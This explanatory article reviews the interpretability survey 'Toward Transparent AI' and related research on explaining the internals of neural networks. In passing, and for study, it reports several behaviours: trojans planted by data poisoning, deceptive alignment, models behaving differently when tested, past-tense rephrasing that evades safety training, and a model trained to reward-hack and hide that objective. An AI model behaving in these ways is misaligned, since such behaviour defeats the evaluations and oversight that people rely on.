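# The survey "Toward Transparent AI" and the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence

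## What the survey covers and why it was written

*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), by Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, surveys more than 300 works on explaining the internal parts of neural networks, the computer models behind most current artificial intelligence. Räuker worked independently, Ho at the research group Epoch, and Casper and Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They first posted the survey in July 2022, presented it in February 2023 at SaTML, the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and issued a final version that August. The conference proceedings (IEEE, 2023) also include papers on backdoors, data poisoning and attacks on privacy.

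"Toward Transparent AI" was written for the AI community in general, with safety as its main concern. It is meant to serve as a reference on existing methods and to guide later research. Its starting point is the growth of machine learning. The computing power used to train these systems rose by a factor of ten billion between 2010 and 2022, and people increasingly use neural networks where safe, predictable behaviour is critical.

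On 9 February 2023, while the conference was still running, Casper began The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of twelve posts on the forum LessWrong, and described the survey as its prequel. In the opening post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), Casper argued that interpretability research was not very productive and was far removed from engineering practice. The opinions in the sequence are Casper's own, not necessarily those of the survey's co-authors.

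### The parts of a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by means of a very large number of small sums. The unit that does one of these sums is a neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. For a neuron with two inputs:

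a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the neuron's activation. A common choice of f keeps positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With this f, weights of 3 and −1, and a constant of 0, inputs of 1 and 2 give an activation of 1, while inputs of 0.5 and 2 give a total of −0.5 and so an activation of 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

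During training, a program sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusting the weights a little at a time to shrink the error. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers (a vector), which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Räuker and colleagues also use "neuron", as is common, for the grid of activations that a single small filter produces as it slides across an image.

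An engineer with access to the network can print all of its billion weights, but she can't tell from the printout whether the network recognises dogs by their shape or by the grass they tend to stand on.

### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually judge a network by its score on a test set, which is a set of examples they held back from training. This method is weak because the test examples normally come from the same source as the training data. Suppose most X-rays of sick patients came from one hospital, whose machine prints a small mark in the corner of the image. A network that learned to detect the mark would do well on the training images and just as well on the test images.

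Something similar happened in 2020, when researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). The networks scored well on new images from the collection they had trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Networks trained on a collection from a single region failed in the same way, although the researchers had expected such a collection to contain fewer misleading regularities.

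Newer models still have this problem. *MedQA-MM* (2026) deals with multiple-choice questions about medical images, which a model can sometimes answer from hints in the wording. Removing giveaway differences in length between the answer options lowered accuracy by 6.58 percentage points across 306 cases, and removing hints in spatial wording lowered it by 4.77 points across 101 cases. These modest falls are compatible with models that use the image much of the time, but a single accuracy figure does not separate the answers that came from the image from those that came from the hints. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) also found that models scored well partly by using the position of the answer options and memorised answer formats.

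Tests can also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of harmful requests that get past a model's safety training when the user rephrases them in the past tense. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts among the threats to the validity of evaluations.

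"Toward Transparent AI," which was written before most of this evidence appeared, argues that conditions in use may differ from conditions in testing, and that the goal developers wrote down may reward behaviour they did not intend. It adds that even a user who knows about a flaw may find it hard to repair without knowing what inside the network produces it.

These cases are evidence against relying on test scores, but they support looking inside the network less clearly, because better tests found both problems. Testing on images from other hospitals revealed the fault in the X-ray networks, and rewriting the questions revealed the hints in the medical benchmark. The argument for looking inside is strongest when nobody knows which better test to run. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Casper gave the example of trojans, flaws planted in a network to make it misbehave when a chosen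 trigger appears in the input. Unless a tester happens on the trigger, the network looks normal from outside. Casper put deceptive alignment in the same class, since a deceptively aligned model behaves well throughout training and testing but would behave badly in response to some trigger that comes up in neither.

### What counts as inner interpretability

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that describes how a system behaves in terms that people can understand. The requirement that people understand the description is essential, because the most accurate description of a network would be its full list of weights, which no person could follow. The definition is otherwise very wide, and would include asking a chatbot a hundred questions and noting a pattern in its mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to a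 similar breadth in Casper's opening post, commenting that it left unclear what counted as interpretability work.

The survey avoids most of that difficulty by covering only inner interpretability, meaning methods that help people understand a network's internal structures and representations. It groups these methods by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations.

The survey therefore leaves out several well-known families of methods. Input attribution, one of the most common approaches, marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output, such as pixels in a photograph. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, as do many adversarial techniques, which search for inputs that fool the network. Neurosymbolic methods combine a network with explicit symbolic rules. "Toward Transparent AI" states that the excluded methods are no less valuable for building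 safe AI and that the field needs a diverse set of techniques. The authors focused on inner methods to keep the survey to a manageable size and because they thought these methods well suited to finding out how to modify a model, reverse engineering its solution to a task, and detecting knowledge that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal.

The exclusions are not absolute. The survey covers attribution when researchers use it to measure the influence of an internal neuron instead of a pixel. It also covers adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs designed to fool it, because this changes the representations the network forms. What a method explains is a safer guide to whether it belongs in the survey than the technique it uses.

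### Six reasons to look inside

A beneficial AI system needs to have the right objectives and pursue them effectively. Räuker and colleagues expect interpretability to help mainly with pursuing objectives effectively, and do not offer it as a way to choose them. They give six motivations for studying it.

The need for open-ended evaluation follows most directly from the weakness of test sets. A test set checks for problems its designer thought of, whereas examining the network's workings may reveal a problem that nobody had in mind. Casper calls this the key value of interpretability tools because it helps people oversee AI systems. The survey uses offensive language as an example. No dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, and nobody can write a rule that identifies them all, but people can usually recognise one when they see it. A tool that produced examples of what a filter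 wrongly lets through would make use of that ability.

Two further motivations are showcasing failure and fixing bugs. Knowing why a model goes wrong helps researchers recognise similar failures elsewhere and gives regulators a concrete basis for rules on deployed systems. Developers can also use this knowledge to repair the model by redesigning the network, training it further, or training it on examples that exploit the fault. In the interview with Filan, Casper agreed that finding and fixing bugs was roughly the point of interpretability, though he granted that many colleagues put more weight on other aims.

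Accountability matters after a misuse or failure, when a court or regulator has to establish who is responsible. Casper told Filan that this was a good use of interpretability tools but probably not one that would "save us all". A related legal need arises before deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that work.

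Opinions differ most on the motivation of improving basic understanding. "Toward Transparent AI" expresses the hope that knowing more about how networks learn could lead to better models and better forecasts of progress in AI. Filan argued that if people are going to rely on neural networks for important things, a science of what goes on in them seems well worth having. Casper did not dispute this in principle, but people had been making much the same case for basic research since about 2017, and by May 2023 Casper saw no particularly remarkable progress from it. That is a reason for caution about the pace of basic research, but it hardly proves that such work cannot succeed, since six years is a short time for a science.

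The remaining motivation is "microscope AI", which means using a network as an instrument for studying something else. The survey cites Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of proposals for building safe advanced AI for this idea. If a model has become better than any person at some task, it may have learned regularities that no person knows, and people could learn them from a thorough explanation of how the model works. Amodei makes a similar case about biology, where models have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequence data.

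### The risk of speeding up capabilities

Understanding why a network works well also carries a risk, because it can help people build a more powerful one. The survey lists improved models among the benefits it hopes for, but Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretability research should not increase capabilities in ways that make oversight harder. Insights into existing models might lead directly to stronger ones. Interpretability might also arrive only as a by-product of greater ability, as when large language models "explain" their reasoning on request, which they can do only because they are so broadly capable. The survey recommends work that improves interpretability without a commensurate increase in capabilities, with safety as the principal goal.

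This standard is hard to apply because researchers often cannot tell in advance what an insight will be useful for, and the survey offers no measure of what would count as commensurate. "Toward Transparent AI" also says that interpretable systems should not perform worse or need much more computing power, because developers would then drop the safer practice in favour of the more competitive one.

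A reader of EIS I asked Casper about dual-use concerns, particularly for basic research. Casper answered that these concerns apply to alignment work in general, and that interpretability tools most likely carry less of this risk than reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Casper added that the sequence was aimed at useful tools such as fairly simple debugging aids, which need not achieve record performance on anything dangerous. This is a fair answer for debugging tools but a weaker one for basic research, which the reader had asked about in particular.

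### How the authors gathered the literature

Räuker and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier surveys and critiques that overlap with theirs. They say their survey differs in its focus on inner interpretability methods and AI safety, and in its attention to links with other fields, such as adversarial robustness and network compression.

A reader asked one of the authors how they had analysed and systematised over 300 papers. The author replied that classifying the work by parts of the network had helped to split up the problem. The author also mentioned a lot of effort, several shared documents that "got very messy", and Connected Papers, a website that maps related publications. The author had also worked on interpretability for some time and gradually formed a mental picture of the field. The reply contains no search terms and no rule for selecting papers.

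The survey is best treated as a selection by specialists. It is a good guide to the kinds of method that exist, but weaker evidence of how common each kind is, or of a gap in the literature where it cites nothing. It probably leans somewhat towards its authors' own interests, and at least seven of the works it cites have Casper as an author. Casper also mentions a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers that Alon Jacovi compiled in 2023. Three hundred works would be about 6 per cent of that number, although the dataset covers interpretability in general and the survey covers only inner methods. The conference version fits the three hundred works into twenty pages, so most get no more than a clause.

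## How to classify a method by the part of the network it explains

Räuker and colleagues classify a method by which part of the network it explains (weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations) and by whether it works during or after training. An intrinsic method changes the training to make the network easier to understand. A post hoc method studies an already trained network.

The wording of a method's results usually shows which part of the network the method explains. For example, "Neuron 212 responds to dogs" explains a neuron, while "This direction in the activations of layer 5 stands for dogs" explains a representation, even though the layer consists of neurons.

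Räuker and colleagues classify methods first by the part of the network they explain because they think that how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer with a goal than when it is applied. They don't argue the point further, but the order makes sense for repairs, since an engineer can switch off a single faulty neuron but needs a different remedy for a fault spread over a whole layer. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, similarly predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will win and that different parts of a network will need different ones. But for someone who has to examine a finished model and cannot retrain it, timing is the better first question because it rules out every intrinsic method at once.

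The scheme has 21 subsections. Eighteen describe families of methods, and three describe hazards, which are properties of networks that lead interpreters astray.

| Part explained | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning | Weight masking | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning | Dataset-based methods; feature synthesis; perturbation and ablation; gradient-based attribution | Polysemantic neurons; frivolous neurons |
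| Subnetworks | Sparsity; modularity | Modular partitionings; circuits analysis | |
| Representations | Self-explaining models; adversarial training; disentanglement; tokens and attention | Tokens and attention (the same subsection); concept vectors; probing; representation comparison | |

Only one of the 21 kinds of method is about circuits, the small groups of neurons and weights that perform one task. This count is a poor measure of how much research has been done on each kind.

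### Weights

A network that learns a new task tends to forget its old ones. Researchers in continual learning try to prevent this, and some of their methods let particular weights change more for some tasks than for others. The weights then specialise, and an engineer can describe each one by the task it serves. Other methods add new neurons when a new task arrives, which discourages any one neuron from serving unrelated tasks. Räuker and colleagues point out that researchers had not developed either approach for interpretation. An engineer also learns little about how the network performs a task from knowing which weights serve it.

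In weight masking, a program learns which weights of a trained network it can switch off while the network keeps its performance on a chosen part of the data, such as photographs of dogs. The remaining weights are sufficient for that subtask, and the evidence is causal because the program removed the others. But the result depends on the chosen data, and a network with more weights than it needs may contain several sets that work equally well.

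Researchers can often remove nearly all of a network's weights with little or no loss of performance, though sometimes only after further training. These frivolous weights are a hazard because a researcher can spend a long time explaining a weight that does almost nothing.

### Single neurons

The simplest way to study a neuron is to search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues developed a more systematic version called "network dissection", which compares a neuron's responses with a large set of labelled concepts. A common measure of the match is intersection over union, which divides the number of cases where the neuron fires and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true.

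Suppose a neuron fires on 200 image patches, 250 patches show a dog, and 150 patches are in both groups. The union is 200 + 250 − 150 = 300 patches, so the score is 150/300 = 0.5. The neuron is clearly related to dogs, since three quarters of the patches it fires on show one. But it doesn't fire on 100 of the dog patches, and it fires on 50 patches without a dog.

The score alone does not distinguish these two kinds of error. A neuron that fired on 150 of 300 dog patches, and on no other patches, would also score 0.5. The score does not measure whether the network uses the neuron to recognise dogs, or how the neuron responds to pictures outside the dataset. It also depends on how strong an activation has to be to count as firing.

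Later researchers extended dissection to logical combinations of concepts. Suppose the 50 remaining patches all show cats, the dataset has 60 cat patches, and no patch shows both animals. The formula "dog or cat" covers 310 patches, 200 of which activate the neuron, so the score rises to 200/310, or about 0.65. The longer description fits better, but it does not show whether the neuron detects one thing, such as fur, or two. Other extensions use captioning methods to describe the patches in ordinary language. Researchers have used these tools to find undesirable biases in networks, but every dataset-based method depends on how varied the examples and how good the labels are.

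Feature synthesis creates inputs instead of taking them from a dataset. A program starts with an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to increase the neuron's activation. It can also produce a varied batch by rewarding differences between the images, or adjust the input of an image generator instead of the pixels. The resulting images can be hard to interpret. Judy Borowski and colleagues found in 2020 that natural images that strongly activate a neuron can help people predict its responses better than synthetic images do.

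Both approaches establish only what a neuron responds to. Ablation tests what the neuron does by switching it off. If a neuron is the network's only reliable dog detector, ablating it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. But the effect depends on the rest of the network. For example, either of two neurons might be enough to keep accuracy at 90 per cent, while removing both drops it to 50 per cent. Ablating either one alone would then change nothing, so each would look useless.

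Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging a neuron's contribution over all possible orders of adding the neurons. In the example, whichever neuron comes first adds 40 points and the other adds none, so each gets a value of 20. Räuker and colleagues report that this method has helped researchers find neurons to remove or modify to reduce bias. They also warn that such an average is a limited causal explanation. In the example, it would not show that the two neurons are substitutes.

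Gradient-based attribution estimates influence with less computation. It calculates how much the output would change if a neuron's activation changed very slightly. The estimate relies on a straight-line approximation, so it can be wrong about larger changes. For example, the neuron described earlier, with weights of 3 and −1, gives 0 for inputs of 0.5 and 2. Suppose the first input comes from another neuron. A slight change in that input leaves the result at 0, so the method assigns the other neuron no influence, even though raising the input to 1 would raise the result to 1.

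### Subnetworks

A neuron with ten incoming connections is easier to trace than one with a thousand, so developers make networks sparse by pruning weights or penalising them during training. In some cases they can remove almost 99 per cent of the weights with little loss of performance. Sparsity simplifies the relationships between neurons, but it may not make individual neurons easier to interpret. Researchers who applied dissection to pruned networks found no improvement.

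Modularity divides a network into parts that people can study separately. Developers can build separate branches, or keep the modules connected but make them compete for access to information. Researchers can also look for modules after training by grouping neurons according to their connections or the inputs and outputs they are associated with. Räuker and colleagues judge that grouping neurons after training has had very limited success, and suggest combining it with training that encourages modularity.

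Circuits analysis explains how a single subnetwork does its job, without trying to divide up the whole network. It uses weight masks, datasets, feature synthesis or ablation. Its main limit is the effort it takes. Many of the successes that "Toward Transparent AI" describes involved toy models and long work by experts, and the survey predicts that practical use will require automation.

### Representations

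Asking a person for an explanation usually works better than examining their brain, and self-explaining models apply the same idea to networks. Some classify an image by its similarity to learned prototypes, so the explanation is that the input resembles those examples. Others learn from explanations written by people, and large language models can generate explanations of their own answers when prompted. David Alvarez Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed that explanations should be understandable, faithful to the decision, and stable across similar inputs. Faithfulness is the hardest of these to achieve, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

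Adversarial training tends to make a network's representations easier to interpret, and feature synthesis works better on adversarially trained networks. However, making a network more robust may reduce its accuracy, possibly because some patterns that predict the right answer are also easy to exploit.

The goal of disentanglement is a layer in which each neuron corresponds to one concept. With supervision, developers choose the concepts and train a "bottleneck" layer to represent them, but the layer can also carry other information. Without supervision, they may make neurons compete for activation or penalise overlapping activity. The survey cites a proof that unsupervised disentanglement cannot work in general unless developers build in assumptions about both the model and the data.

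Concept vector methods are used to identify directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts, without changing the network. Räuker and colleagues describe them as post hoc solutions to the same problem that disentanglement addresses. These methods are limited because networks seem to represent more concepts than a layer has independent directions, and because one direction can stand for unrelated things at different activation strengths.

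In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, researchers can study the representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) and the attention values that determine how much each token draws on the others. The survey classifies these methods as both post hoc and intrinsic, because some researchers read attention maps from finished models, while the ConceptTransformer has attention over user-chosen concepts built in. Attention maps may not be faithful explanations, though it is tempting to read them as explanations. Many of a network's attention heads may also be unnecessary.

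Probing tests whether a representation contains a certain kind of information. A researcher records the network's activations on examples that vary in some quality, then trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the quality from the activations. A probe on a network that reads chest X-rays might correctly predict which hospital each image came from. This would show that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it for its diagnosis. If the probe fails, the information may still be present, since the probe may have been too simple to detect it.

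Representation comparison methods measure how similar the layers of two networks are. A good measure should be sensitive to differences that affect behaviour and insensitive to those that don't. "Toward Transparent AI" reports that two of the most common measures, canonical correlation analysis and centered kernel alignment, each fail one of these requirements.

Some failures affect methods in all these categories. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that attribution, probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Classifying a method helps a reader anticipate particular errors, but the explanations it produces still need to be validated.

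### Frivolous and polysemantic neurons

Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of frivolous neuron in 2019. Prunable neurons can be removed without adjusting the rest of the network, while redundant neurons can be removed if the weights are adjusted. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, and the next layer multiplies one by 2 and the other by 3, a single neuron with a weight of 5 can replace both. Ablating a frivolous neuron may have no effect, and an interpreter may find a pattern in its activity that has no bearing on the output. Compression may help. In one experiment that the survey cites, the neurons left after compression were more interpretable, and performance changed only marginally.

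Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features, and Räuker and colleagues treat them as a serious obstacle. An interpretation of such a neuron is more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and attackers can exploit its unexpected responses. Räuker and colleagues leave open why these neurons form, but they mention a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons represent information more efficiently, based on the observation that neurons with one meaning tended to acquire others during training.

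The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing features as overlapping combinations of neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to other units.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

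Cammarata blames the polysemantic neurons in an early image model partly on its architecture and partly on weak tools. On this account, most neurons that still look polysemantic have expanded from one concept to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This would fit the survey's observation that neurons acquire meanings during training, but would make those meanings much less arbitrary.

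The 90 per cent figure is imprecise, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts and what the auditor accepts as one thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with more rigorous methods, found that most neurons in another Qwen model had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert layers (blocks of neurons that each process only some of the tokens) raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

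Anthropic's fellows programme produced related evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention "John".

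That neuron is polysemantic by the survey's definition because unrelated inputs activate it, but judged by its output, it does one simple thing. The finding from Shone and Dunlap therefore suggests that researchers who looked only at inputs overestimated the problem of polysemanticity. It does not show that the survey was wrong about what neurons respond to. The words "at once" also leave open the possibility that a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions.

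Other researchers are less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but no significant update to the big picture. There is also contrary evidence from an older image classifier, AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet less well than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Since Cammarata attributes much of the mess to early architectures, this result doesn't settle the matter for current language models.

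Model size may be the harder problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed for one token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if nearly all of these neurons have one clear job, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. Interpreters in late 2026 have better reason to start with neurons than they did when the survey was written, but they should check both the inputs and the output before naming any of them.

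### Sparse autoencoders as a test of the scheme

Sparse autoencoders became prominent after the survey appeared, as a way around polysemantic neurons. They are small extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them on activations from finished language models. If x is the vector of activations, the autoencoder computes

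c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of the matrix M is a feature, c lists how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features. α sets the balance between the two terms. In the small model Pythia-70M, x has 512 numbers, so a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 features.

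Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature by having a language model describe it from sample texts and then predict its activations on other texts. The features scored better on average than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Scores also varied between features. The first five in one layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

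A sparse autoencoder's features are directions in a layer's activations, so the method belongs under representations. It is less clear whether the method is intrinsic or post hoc. The autoencoder learns units that are meant to have one meaning each, which is the aim of disentanglement, and the survey classes disentanglement as intrinsic. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also presents sparse autoencoders as a strategy to "disentangle features in superposition". In his sequence, written after the survey, Casper complained about how much such work repeats. The case for calling the method post hoc is that the language model has already finished training and does not change. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) similarly separates attempts to prevent superposition during training from dictionaries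 learned afterwards.

Under the survey's scheme, sparse autoencoders are post hoc methods for representations, provided that "during training" refers to training the network under study and not the tool. The most similar methods in the survey are concept vectors. A sparse autoencoder can learn a dictionary with more features than the layer has dimensions, which addresses one weakness of concept vectors, the shortage of independent directions. The proof about unsupervised disentanglement is still a reason for caution, because the method relies on the assumption that the true features are sparse.

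### Where the categories overlap

Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme sometimes separates related methods. Continual learning appears under both weights and neurons, although both versions use the same idea. Methods for subnetworks are often applications of methods for weights or neurons, and analyzing attention resembles circuits analysis. Polysemanticity, which the survey discusses under neurons, is a special case of the entanglement it discusses under representations.

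Newer methods can also fit more than one category. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. The method belongs with those for subnetworks because that is what its results explain. Anyone judging it would still have to consider the limits of single-neuron methods, because a circuit diagram is no more reliable than the labels on its parts.

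## How to test an explanation and judge whether a tool is useful

Searching a dataset for the inputs that most excite a neuron will always produce a list, and people are good at finding a theme in a list. Räuker and colleagues therefore treat whatever an interpretability method produces as a hypothesis. They complain that researchers very often present such hypotheses as conclusions after doing little more than looking at their method's output. An interpretation is worth believing only if it yields falsifiable predictions that come true. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of data tested.

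### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe how easily a convincing interpretation can be wrong. They gave Google's language model BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They then picked random neurons in the last layer and, for each one, read the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most.

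In the Quora collection, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have reported that the neuron responds to song titles.

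Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets but only 14 per cent of the randomly drawn sets, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. Random directions in the layer's activations also looked as meaningful as neurons, since both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of their sets.

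Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to the layout of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, even if the network doesn't use that direction. The percentages are rough because the sample included only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but testing on a second dataset was enough to overturn the song-title interpretation.

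Another of the survey's demands is that an interpretation should come with an estimate of how certain it is. The comparison with random directions is one way to meet this demand. Räuker and colleagues also suggest repeating the procedure several times, comparing the method with simpler ones, and searching for cases in which the interpretation fails.

The survey and the sequence are just as critical of cherry-picking. Researchers tend to publish the neurons and circuits that came out well, often in toy models, which makes a method look more reliable than it is. This may also steer the field towards methods that can explain only simple parts of a network. The remedy is to test on a random sample, or on cases chosen to be hard for the method, instead of cases chosen for their good results. If a method explains nine out of ten hand-picked neurons but three out of ten random ones, an engineer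 examining an unfamiliar network needs to know the result for the random ones.

### Three grades of evidence

Suppose feature synthesis, run on one neuron of an image classifier, produces pictures full of snouts and floppy ears. Someone's judgment from looking at these pictures is the weakest evidence that the neuron detects dogs. The survey calls such judgment a "fraught basis" for a conclusion, and the BERT result shows why.

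It is better to make a simple prediction and check it. A neuron that detects dogs should activate more reliably on photographs with dogs than on photographs without them. If it does, its apparent link to dogs is not an accident, but it may still be responding to grass or dog leads, so a careful tester would also include dogs on sofas and cats on lawns. Räuker and colleagues place improvements in a proxy measure of interpretability at the same level.

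Some methods support such predictions better than others. In the main experiment of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten people saw reference images for one filter of a network and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthesised reference images and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs that activated the filter, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also answered faster and more confidently with the ordinary photographs.

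The ordinary photographs were meant only as a baseline, so this result was embarrassing for a popular method. The task suited the ordinary photographs, though, because the new photographs came from the same collection. It also could not show whether synthesis helps with features that appear in no photograph in the collection. Borowski and colleagues checked for cherry-picking by comparing filters that looked particularly interpretable with randomly chosen ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked filters, but the difference was not significant.

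In the survey's ranking, the strongest evidence for an explanation is that someone can use it to do something useful with the network. Räuker and colleagues name three such uses: designing a new adversarial input, editing the network with a predictable effect, and reverse-engineering a system. To test the supposed dog-detector neuron, an engineer could paste a picture of a snout onto a photograph of a sofa and see whether the network classifies the result as a dog. She could switch the neuron off and check that the network gets worse at recognizing dogs but not cats. Or she could replace the neuron with a short program that does what the neuron supposedly does, and check that the network behaves as before.

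Replacing the neuron is the most demanding of these tests because the program has to be right about inputs that should not activate the neuron as well as those that should. The pasted snout might cause the network's error through other neurons. A useful result is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but not proof, and a correct explanation may have no application yet. "Toward Transparent AI" acknowledges this and supports continued exploratory work, but objects to a field in which hardly anyone moves beyond exploration.

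### Finding planted flaws

Real bugs are a poor test of interpretability tools because nobody knows in advance which bugs a network has. If a tool finds nothing, the network may be sound or the tool may be useless. "Toward Transparent AI" favours a benchmark in which one person plants a flaw in a network and another person tries to find it with the tool.

Trojans suit this purpose well. Suppose a network labels any photograph with a smiley sticker as a bullfrog, but no photograph in the test set has such a sticker. A method that analyses the network's responses to the test set can only describe its normal behaviour. Feature synthesis avoids this limit because it can search for whatever features push the network towards "bullfrog".

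Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put the idea into practice in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by tampering with a small share of its training images. Four triggers were small patches such as a smiley, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects. For example, they took photographs that happened to contain a fork and relabelled them as cicadas. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

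They first tested 16 input attribution tools and made the task easy by supplying images that already contained the trigger. Most did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, a trivial program that marks outlines.

They then tested nine feature synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own, with 1,000 people in ten groups. Nine groups each saw the images from a single method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, people had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time.

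Even the better methods averaged under 50 per cent. The best were two that generate patches to force a chosen wrong answer and one that searches for natural images with a similar effect. No method helped people find the style triggers. The group shown the results of every method did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Different methods succeeded unpredictably on different trojans, and Casper and colleagues concluded that engineers should use several tools instead of looking for a "silver bullet".

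In a result directly relevant to inner interpretability, images that excited the output neuron for the wrong answer helped people more than images for the inner neurons that contributed most to that output. Casper and colleagues suspect that several neurons together usually detect a trigger, and that examining them one at a time turns up much that is irrelevant.

In some ways the test was too easy, because engineers in practice don't have a list of eight candidates and planted trojans tend to be stronger associations than natural bugs. But it covered only 12 flaws in one format, and Casper and colleagues are unsure how much failing it should count against a tool. The three best methods all came from Casper's own line of research, so it would be good for someone with no stake in them to repeat the comparison.

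### Audits of language models

Researchers have since moved the test to language models, where auditors look for a planted behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found it. Such audits are expensive, and nobody can do the same one twice. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can repeat an audit any number of times.

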